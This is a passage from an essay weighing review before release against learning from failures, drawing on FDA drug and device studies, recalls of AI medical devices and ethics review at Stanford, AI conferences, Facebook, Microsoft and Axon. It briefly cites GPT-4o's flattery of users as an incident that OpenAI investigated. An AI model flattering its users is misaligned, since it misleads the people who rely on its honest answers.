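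| The first failure is limited | Yes, to one crash or a series of crashes | Usually, but perhaps not for the worst risks |

The EU requires companies responsible for high-risk systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but its definition leaves out many harms, and nobody has to combine the reports or publish them. California's law applies only to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other place that required reports specifically about AI.

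Tracing a fault requires more than a news article. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get the system's activity logs, details of how its developer built it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases contain none of these. One entry about a chatbot that insulted minorities, probably Tay, lists the cause as "distributional bias", which wouldn't help another developer prevent the same attack. OpenAI had the training records for GPT-4o, so it could explain the model's flattery in much more detail. Other developers could learn from the case because OpenAI chose to publish its explanation.

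Governments could require reports and logs fairly soon. Hosted models are already easier to repair than cars, since no owner has to bring one in for repair, but governments can do much less about model weights that people have already copied. People can also learn from a first failure only if it leaves them able to apply the lesson, which is why even Wildavsky made an exception for errors from which nobody could recover.

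## Drugs and medical devices: whether approval before sale reduces failures

In medicine, researchers can measure fairly well what review before release achieves. The FDA has decided for decades which drugs may go on sale in the United States, and it has overseen medical devices since 1976. It publishes reports of problems with products already on the market, and it has sometimes loosened the rules for some products but not for similar ones.

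### Why strictly reviewed devices have more recalls

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Companies can usually sell a Class I device, such as a tongue depressor, without review. Most Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need 510(k) clearance. To get it, the company has to show, often with laboratory tests alone, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

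*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled 27% of the 310 devices with premarket approval, the stricter review, and 11% of the 28,246 with 510(k) clearance. After allowing for how long each device had been on sale, the rate of first recalls was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval. For the most serious type of recall, the rate was 7.3 times as high.

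The FDA sends the riskiest devices to strict review, so the higher recall rate for Class III devices doesn't show that strict review fails. If companies would have had to recall half of these devices without clinical trials (an invented figure), the trials would have nearly halved the recall rate, and it would still be two and a half times the rate for other devices. Nobody knows how the same devices would have done with less review, so the recall figures alone can't show whether the trials reduced recalls.

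Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. As Dubin and colleagues point out, companies and the FDA study Class III devices more closely after approval, so they probably find a larger share of the faults. A high recall rate can therefore partly reflect good monitoring.

Many earlier researchers had made the opposite mistake. They looked only at recalled devices, found that most had come through the lighter 510(k) route, and concluded that this route was more dangerous. In Dubin's data, 97% of recalled devices had come through it, but so had 99% of all devices. Some researchers had probably also counted every approved modification of a Class III device as a new device. In one study, researchers counted nearly 6,000 Class III devices over nine years and found a 0.45% chance of a serious recall, whereas Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten years and found a chance of about 6%.

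Researchers have also made more informative comparisons for devices, both between Europe and the United States and from before to after a rule change. The evidence on drugs is older and mostly less direct.

### Drugs and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960, is the best-known example used to argue for strict drug review. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, points out that the FDA kept it off the American market under an existing law, which let it block a drug if the company hadn't shown it was safe. Some American doctors had received thalidomide for experimental use, which the FDA hardly regulated at the time. Thalidomide is therefore a good example of review before sale preventing harm, but not of the benefits of the stricter law that Congress passed in response.

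That law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, made three main changes. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA no longer had to decide on a drug within 180 days. It also gained the power to supervise and stop clinical trials, which dealt more directly with how thalidomide had reached Americans.

Sam Peltzman, an economist, estimated how much the law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of formulas already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. A comparison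 with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

Critics soon called the extra wait for new drugs "drug lag", according to Econlib. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from going without effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

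Peltzman's prediction is less certain than it looks because it relies on only fifteen years of data. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes this drop to market conditions. If that is wrong, the law probably explains less of the later decline. More importantly for this dispute, the article leaves out the law's effects on safety. It is good evidence that the cost of review, C in the decision rule, can be large, but it provides almost no evidence of how many failures review prevents.

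### What drug review misses

Drug review doesn't catch every safety problem. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs* that 32% of them had at least one new safety problem serious enough for official action. The 123 actions were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest kind) and 59 safety announcements.

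The size and length of drug trials explain much of this. Most of the main trials behind drug approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million. The same rule applies to tests of AI models. A six-month trial also can't reveal harm that takes two years to develop. Downing told Pharmacy Times that new risks emerged an average of four years after approval, so many patients took the drugs before anyone knew about the risks.

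People who favour early release can reasonably point out that even this expensive form of review missed problems in a third of the 222 drugs, though supporters of review can reply that only three were bad enough to withdraw. Neither figure shows how many disasters review prevents, because most of those would have come from drugs that the FDA rejected or that companies abandoned after a bad trial, and Downing's data don't include those drugs.

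Some evidence suggests that the quality of the review matters. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA substantial fees in return for faster decisions, and the FDA aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied whether drugs approved just before such deadlines were less safe. After the FDA found mistakes in their first figures, the researchers corrected them in July 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed many.

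The corrected gap, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the much larger second group, is larger than chance would usually produce. Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved near deadlines, over a period that partly overlaps with Carpenter's. The simplest explanation is that hurried reviewers miss things. But difficult applications probably take longer to review, so they are more likely to be pending near the deadline. Those drugs might have caused more problems however long the FDA had spent on them. The selection effect can therefore appear even among drugs that went through the same kind of review.

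### Devices sold in Europe and the United States

Europe and the United States reviewed similar devices differently for many years, which allows a better comparison. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies approve devices. In the 2000s, they checked that a high-risk device was safe and performed as intended, but companies didn't have to prove that it helped patients, which the FDA did require for Class III devices.

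Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 27% had an alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. Adjusted for time, type of treatment, regulatory route and company size, the hazard of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for the devices approved first in the EU.

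That estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because only 11 of the devices approved first in the United States had an alert or recall. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because companies choose where to apply first and may have taken their less proven devices to Europe, where approval was easier. The group approved first in the EU also includes 103 devices that had no American approval. If their makers did not apply because they expected the FDA to refuse, American review protected American patients from those devices without examining them. If they did not apply for commercial reasons, the comparison makes American review look better than it was.

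A better comparison is hard to make because much of the European information was secret. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, found only one earlier report that directly compared recalls in the United States and Europe, and an industry group had paid a consulting firm to write it. According to the review, when researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 devices with British safety alerts for basic information, such as which body had approved the device, only four manufacturers provided it.

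American patients waited longer for devices because of the stricter review. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, for devices sold in both the US and the EU, the median gap between approvals was about a month for those that needed only 510(k) clearance and just over three years for those that needed a new premarket approval. Hwang told TCTMD that the FDA could be faster with devices that have strong early evidence of a large benefit. The EU has since tightened its rules for high-risk devices, so the comparison applies to the old European system.

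### How much testing is worthwhile

Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that stricter review reduces failures, but they don't show whether the reduction is worth the delay. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to answer this question for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used monthly data on stents at many European and American hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

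| | Approved in the United States | Sold only in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stents with a published clinical trial | 85% | 20% |
| Average number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |

European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier.

Some of the stents on sale in Europe were also in American trials, so Grennan and Town could check whether the trials taught doctors anything. At first, European doctors seemed about equally uncertain about the stents in trials and the others. Over time, their use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier, as one would expect if the trials were showing them which stents worked. Neither change occurred with the other stents. European doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from just using a stent, unsurprisingly, since nobody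 was systematically recording which patients got which stent and how they did afterwards.

The stent evidence is a problem for the argument that products have to be released before people can learn about them. In Gans's model of AI adoption, people learn about harm only through use, but with stents the trials were informative and ordinary use wasn't. Ordinary use may be more informative for software, because the developer can record every conversation. But the developer also needs to know what happened to the user afterwards, which those records often don't include.

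Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate the best length for the trials. Longer trials reduce the risk that patients get a poor stent, but they delay good stents and cost companies about $1.6 million a month. The total benefit to patients and companies was highest when trials before approval lasted at least 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required. This would have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3% to 7%. The difference between the American rules and the best policy was too small to detect in the data. The best length was shorter when trials cost more and longer when existing stents were good, since patients then lose less by waiting.

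If doctors could learn as much from monitoring ordinary use after release as from trials, at no extra cost, the benefit would rise by 15% to 18%. That is an extreme case, but it suggests regulators could safely shorten trials if they first set up a reliable way to record results after release.

Stent makers had to meet similar safety standards in both places, so Grennan and Town measured the value of learning whether a stent works well. Their results can't show what would happen if nobody checked safety. In LSE Business Review, they also urged care in applying their results to other products. Stents are unusually well suited to trials because many patients need them and heart specialists follow the results closely.

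### What happened when the FDA loosened its rules

The strongest evidence against strict review comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), by Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University. Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of device into a lower class. On its own initiative, the FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II, so new versions needed only a lighter review instead of premarket approval. Another 56 types moved from Class II to Class I, which largely removed review because companies could sell new versions without clearance.

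Rogers compared each type with similar types whose class stayed the same:

effect = change in the reclassified type − change in the similar types

This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general improvement in medicine. It also deals with part of the selection effect, because it doesn't matter if the reclassified devices were always safer, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In the preferred version, Rogers matched each type to two others with similar records before the change. Rogers also tried two other comparison groups: devices for similar illnesses, and devices that the FDA reclassified later.

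Companies responded strongly to lighter review. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies that Rogers cites, the FDA's requirements cost an average of $75 million for a premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k) clearance. Companies submitted one new device a year in a device type before it moved from Class III to Class II, and about three more a year afterward. Companies with little experience of the FDA increased their submissions the most. After a move from Class II to Class I, the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by roughly 30% when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by less than half that when human coders did the matching.

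The safety results differ between the two kinds of change. The figures below, from the preferred comparison, are reports per year per device type.

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations before the change | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Estimated effect on hospitalisations | +2.97 | −1.77 |
| Deaths before the change | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Estimated effect on deaths | +0.89 | −0.43 |

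When types of device moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% compared with what Rogers would have expected without the change. Deaths also fell, although that result is less certain. The chance that at least one new patent for a type of device mentioned safety features roughly doubled, which suggests that companies paid more attention to safety.

Rogers thinks lawsuits explain much of this. In the 1990s, a company whose device had FDA clearance could often use the clearance as a defence in court. Companies lost this defence when a device moved to Class I, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Three findings fit this explanation. Large companies, which can pay damages, became much more likely to patent safety improvements. Small companies responded less, and a larger share of the claims against them ended in bankruptcy, which is consistent with Shavell's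 argument about companies that can't pay. And when the FDA moved some other devices to Class I in 2015, after their makers had already lost the legal defence, Rogers found no detectable change in safety.

This is good evidence that liability can sometimes replace review. Even the 2015 result favours looser rules, because companies stopped needing clearance without facing any new threat of lawsuits, and safety didn't noticeably worsen.

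The results for devices moved from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. Rogers reports no consistent change in safety across the comparisons, which is true of life-threatening events but not of hospitalisations. All three comparisons estimated about three more hospitalisations a year, and the rise was statistically significant in the preferred one. Companies kept some legal protection after this change, so Rogers didn't expect safety to improve. Part of the rise may reflect greater use of the devices, but Rogers could match only three of the twelve device types to records of medical procedures, too few to correct for this.

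### How reliable the safety estimates are

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a more basic problem in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides about an earlier version of the article. Fiedler called the safety estimates for the move from Class III to Class II "somewhat noisy", with mixed signs. The decline after the move from Class II to Class I was much clearer, but Fiedler doubted whether the data could support it.

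The FDA's database of injury reports includes those from hospitals and other health providers since 1991, from distributors since 1993 and from manufacturers only since 1996. The FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, so Rogers's figures for the years before the change come largely from a time when many reports were missing. Two types of device could look equally safe in those years only because the database held few reports about either.

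A type of device with 0.14 hospitalisations a year can't have 1.77 fewer, so the estimate must mean that reports rose by at least 1.6 a year for the comparison devices and by much less, if at all, for the reclassified ones. A reduction of 61% to 71% implies that reports for the reclassified devices also rose, to about one a year. Rogers may be right that they would have risen further under the old rules, but the result depends on the new reports affecting both groups in the same way.

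Rogers partly answers this. The government strictly enforces the duty to report serious injuries, which makes it less likely that companies stopped reporting. For 15 of the types that moved to Class I, Rogers could divide injuries by the number of procedures, and the results were similar. This deals with changes in use, but not with the missing early reports. The 2015 result is more helpful because manufacturers had been in the database for nearly twenty years by then, though a small change could have gone undetected. The evidence is fairly good that looser rules didn't make these low-risk devices more dangerous, but weaker that they made the devices much safer.

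### Which products the result applies to

The devices that moved to Class I included hospital beds and ventilator tubing. In 1998, the FDA chose devices that had no reported deaths in the previous years and whose safe performance was well understood. Any change in the device also had to be either easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk, and modifications had to be unlikely to create a new type of device.

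The devices that moved from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses and spinal fusion devices, were riskier, but they too had long records. The FDA took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses for daytime wear, largely because the evidence was in companies' confidential applications, and it kept lenses for overnight wear in Class III. Fiedler thought the results for this group probably wouldn't apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA had picked unusual ones to reclassify. Fiedler was also somewhat worried about the devices that moved to Class I, because if they really were like the devices in the comparison group, it is unclear why the FDA had originally put the two in different classes.

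Rogers agrees that the results apply to established devices, and estimated how old a device type must be before moving it to a lower class improves safety rather than harming it. On average, the threshold was about 30 years after the type's introduction for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. More than 80% of Class III types are over 30 years old, which Rogers takes as a sign that the FDA could reclassify many more. But if Fiedler is right that the reclassified devices were unusual, age alone isn't a safe basis for deciding which others to reclassify.

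Rogers's results therefore support loosening review once people know a lot about how a product fails, but not skipping it at the start. Rogers calls review before sale a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products. People know far less about how a frontier AI model fails than about how a hospital bed does. A frontier model is usually less than a year old when the next one replaces it, users can't easily tell what has changed, and an update can add abilities that no earlier model had. Light rules would suit an old, narrow AI tool with a good record, such as a spam filter, much better.

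### AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices that use AI are the medical products closest to the main subject of the dispute, and most had little testing on patients before release. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024. About three quarters were for radiology. 97% came through the 510(k) route, and only two had premarket approval.

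The companies reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that there was none for 24%. The documents for the remaining 20% didn't make clear whether there was one. The studies were often weak. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials. The design of most of the others was unclear.

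In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to a later version of the list. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial, and only three to a trial of whether patients did better, for example by living longer. Most of the trials measured accuracy, but a device can read scans accurately without helping anyone if doctors ignore it or would have found the same tumours themselves. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence doesn't prove the FDA did a poor job, since the agency also has unpublished information.

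Some companies tested their devices on clinical data and others didn't, so researchers can compare how often the two groups' devices were recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 950 devices. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. More than half of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual figure for 510(k) devices.

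Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were rare, this means these devices were nearly three times as likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possibility is that these companies sell more devices, so more people could notice a fault.

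Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used Windecker's list of 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled. At first sight, their figures agree closely with Lee's:

| Clinical study | Devices | Share recalled | Estimated chance of a recall within a year, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
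| No | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. After adjustment, their estimated risk was only about a third higher, and the ranges in brackets, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, overlap almost completely. The adjusted figures are for a typical radiology device that combines software with equipment, so they aren't directly comparable with the raw shares, but the gap clearly shrank. Ren and colleagues highlight a hazard of recall 1.39 times as high when information about a study was missing. That figure compares devices with unclear documents to devices with a study, so it doesn't measure the effect of having no study. Its range, from 0.84 to 3.52, also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

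The adjusted estimates are so uncertain partly because Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalled devices with which to test more than 30 possible explanations. One very strong explanation was whether the device included equipment. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. If companies also report fewer clinical studies for devices with equipment, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute recalls caused by hardware faults to the missing studies. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, so their estimate may be too high.

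But Ren's estimate may be too low. Their statistical method shrinks weak effects towards zero, which helps to avoid false alarms but can also hide a real effect. They also adjusted for reports of problems after release. If a company skips a clinical study and misses a fault, the fault may lead first to complaints and then to a recall. The missing study contributed to the recall, but a model that adjusts for the complaints will attribute little of the recall to it. The true difference is probably somewhere between the two estimates, but the data are too limited to say where.

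Neither study can prove that clinical testing prevents recalls. A company that pays for a trial may also write better software and train its customers more carefully, so its devices might have had fewer recalls even without the trial. The FDA's public summaries don't always include what testing a company did. The two studies also draw on largely the same devices, so their agreement on the raw figures isn't independent confirmation. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of software failure, because a company can often fix a fault with an update it doesn't label as a recall.

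Correcting these devices after release has often been slow. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved in November 2024, including 20 that had started more than three years earlier. They suggest that the FDA could require tests on new patients before clearance, or give a temporary clearance that ends unless the company provides evidence from the device's use. The second option would combine review with staged release. If the FDA introduced temporary clearance for some types of device before others, researchers could compare the two groups, as Rogers did. They would learn much more about whether testing prevents failures than they can when companies choose for themselves whether to test.

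## Review by the developer itself: universities, companies and an aircraft maker

Most people who review AI work for the company whose product they examine, unlike reviewers at the FDA. The company's own staff, or a panel it has appointed, usually judge whether a project is acceptable. These reviewers can start early and know the product well, but they depend on an organisation that loses money when a project is delayed.

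Critics speak of ethics washing when an organisation uses ethical review to look responsible without changing what it does. The organisers of a workshop at a 2020 AI conference told VentureBeat (2020) that people could co-opt the idea of "AI for good" in this way. The danger is greatest when harming the public would do little damage to the organisation's reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would do $100 million of harm, that stopping it would cost the company $10 million, and that bad publicity would cost only $5 million because few victims would learn the cause. Reviewers protecting the company's interests would approve the product. If the harm were certain to make the news and the bad publicity would cost $30 million, the same reviewers would stop it. Concern for reputation can therefore protect people, but mainly against harms that they will notice and trace to the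 company.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have boards that review research on human subjects, but federal rules tell these boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Most AI research therefore gets no ethical review at all. In 2020, Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Its power comes from money, since researchers can't receive a grant from a participating programme until they have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

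1. Applicants write a statement of a page or more on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also say how they will reduce those risks in the design of the project.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
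4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks other teams to respond.
5. Those teams reply, sometimes more than once, and may meet the panel's chairs.
6. The panel sends its recommendation to the funding programme, which makes the final decision.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added the requirement for specific design decisions.

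The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked 16 teams (about 40%) to respond, including all six with large grants, and eventually supported every project. One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the tutors on diverse groups of students. Another team, developing a sensor for stress at work, never fully explained how to stop employers from misusing it. The panel accepted a promise to explain in every paper from the project why the privacy features were important, though this would probably do little to restrain an employer.

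The organisers then surveyed the researchers with smaller grants. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, 58% of those who answered said the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). The interval is wide because researchers from only 23 projects replied. In interviews, four people could name a concrete change. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021) describes one project on buildings that sense how their occupants feel. Its leader expanded the team's research on privacy after the panel warned that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff.

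These figures measure what researchers thought of the review, not how much harm it prevented. Some had applied to the programme partly because it included the review, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most researchers. The panel's records are better evidence that it noticed risks, because it raised new ones in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. But nobody knows how many of those risks would have led to harm. A comparison with similar projects that had no review would help, especially if the people judging the results didn't know which projects had been reviewed.

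The survey also gives some support to the charge that such review protects reputations, since 73% of respondents agreed that it had made public criticism of their project less likely. But the wish to avoid criticism also led to real work. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking up harmful uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel. Bernstein and colleagues themselves warn that too gentle a panel could become a form of ethics washing, and report that at least one member wanted to veto several projects.

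The panel's support for every project doesn't prove it was too gentle, since a team that fears losing its grant may fix the problem first. Forty-one approvals in a row are also compatible with a long-run refusal rate of up to about 7%, by the same statistical rule that applies to tests without a failure. A medical researcher worried about the panel's authority because it would face few consequences if a project it had approved later did harm, whereas a board that oversees research on human subjects would be in serious trouble.

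By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. According to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the National Science Foundation, researchers had complained about starting from a blank page, so the form now lists common concerns and includes questions such as whose interests the project leaves out and what could happen if the tool malfunctions. Panel members at first acted like journal referees but now see their job more as coaching. Bias was a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

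The form's examples helped one team realise that its software for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic could be used to design poisons. The team promised to monitor how people used the software, and the panel asked for stronger measures. After consulting government and industry, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review found a serious problem early, but deciding what to do about it was harder.

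### Impact statements at AI conferences

The Stanford panel reviews projects before they start, while academic conferences usually review them when they are nearly finished. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements in the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some with only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 2% for applied ones, which is reasonable, since the effects of a theorem are much harder to foresee. The longest statement, at more than 4,000 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms, though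 word counts are a crude measure.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Of these, 24% discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy and 6% jobs. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and some said their work could harm nobody. Others argued that their method merely improved on existing ones and so made no new misuse possible. Many treated efficiency as good in itself, without saying who would gain from it.

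Authors had little reason to try harder. In a small survey that both groups of researchers cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement. The rules were also confusing. One page said the conference could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, while another said it could reject papers on ethical grounds. According to VentureBeat, reviewers rejected four papers that year for ethical reasons.

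In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included a question on whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. The current question, as reproduced in *ARA* (2026), covers both positive and negative effects. According to the instructions in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), the conference will reject any paper without the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. This means authors can submit a paper without considering its possible harms.

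The conference also has a separate ethics review, which technical reviewers can request by flagging a paper. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions in 2021. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did. Technical reviewers were very inconsistent about which papers to flag. The conference had two separate committees review each of 882 papers. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three papers in common. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

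Many of the flags were mistakes. Among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers agreed there was no problem in about 35% of cases and disagreed in another 26%. The organisers also had to search for words connected with surveillance and withdrawn datasets to find papers that nobody had flagged. The following year, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference. At least 103 of these had no apparent ethical issue, and more than 112 of the flags came without explanation.

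The most direct evidence on whether such reviews change research comes from another AI conference, ICLR, which also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared 446 papers that reviewers had flagged, and that were then rejected or withdrawn, with their later public versions. In 217, it found no change related to the concern. In 153, the authors had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing names from data or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected the paper.

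The 17% figure probably understates how effective ethics review is. If 35% of the flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, the share of justified concerns that led to a real change could be as high as 26%. Nishi and colleagues also couldn't count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 might have made the same changes anyway. Even if the share was 26%, most authors who continued their projects did not change the work that reviewers had objected to.

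Much of this is due to timing, because researchers have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time a conference sees their paper. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the chairs of NAACL, a language technology conference, reached the same conclusion after their own attempt at ethics review. They recommended doing as much of the review as possible before submission and doubted that a conference committee was the right group for it. Nishi and colleagues propose an early ethics check and want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag. NeurIPS has kept its process mostly advisory. According to its call for ethics reviewers (2026), it does not publicly label flagged papers and lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers.

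### Facebook and Microsoft

Companies have often introduced ethical review after a scandal. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. The company had shown some of them fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. The effects were tiny, but the study provoked a furious reaction. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints, that users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no outside body had reviewed the study's ethics.

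Facebook promised to give its researchers more training and to have senior staff scrutinise studies on deeply personal subjects more closely. In June 2016, it published its review procedure in *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016). Employees receive training, managers look at proposals first, and sensitive ones go to a group of staff from several departments. Jackman told MIT Technology Review that the process was largely a response to feedback. Publishing the procedure let outsiders criticise its design, but they couldn't tell how well it worked without knowing which studies the reviewers had changed or refused.

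An outside board might not have prevented the scandal either. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School told Discover that a university board would probably have approved the experiment, because it involved no outright lies and did only minor harm. If so, the case is better evidence about distrust than about failures. Users were angry that Facebook had experimented on them without asking, and a board looking only at the size of the harm could have failed to anticipate that anger.

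Microsoft's process covers products as well as research. Since 2019, employees have had to report any planned use of AI that could deny somebody an important opportunity, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company calls these sensitive uses, and a central office reviews them. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023. The company has sometimes turned down business for such reasons. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that it had refused to supply face recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to use it on everyone officers stopped. The number of submissions suggests that employees use the process, but the share of projects that reviewers stopped or substantially changed would be a much more useful figure.

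### Axon's ethics board

In 2018, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside reviewers with expertise in law, policing, technology and civil rights. The board could publish its views, but its advice was not binding.

At first this worked quite well. In 2019, the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022, after months of review, the board voted eight to four against letting a few police forces try a drone armed with a Taser.

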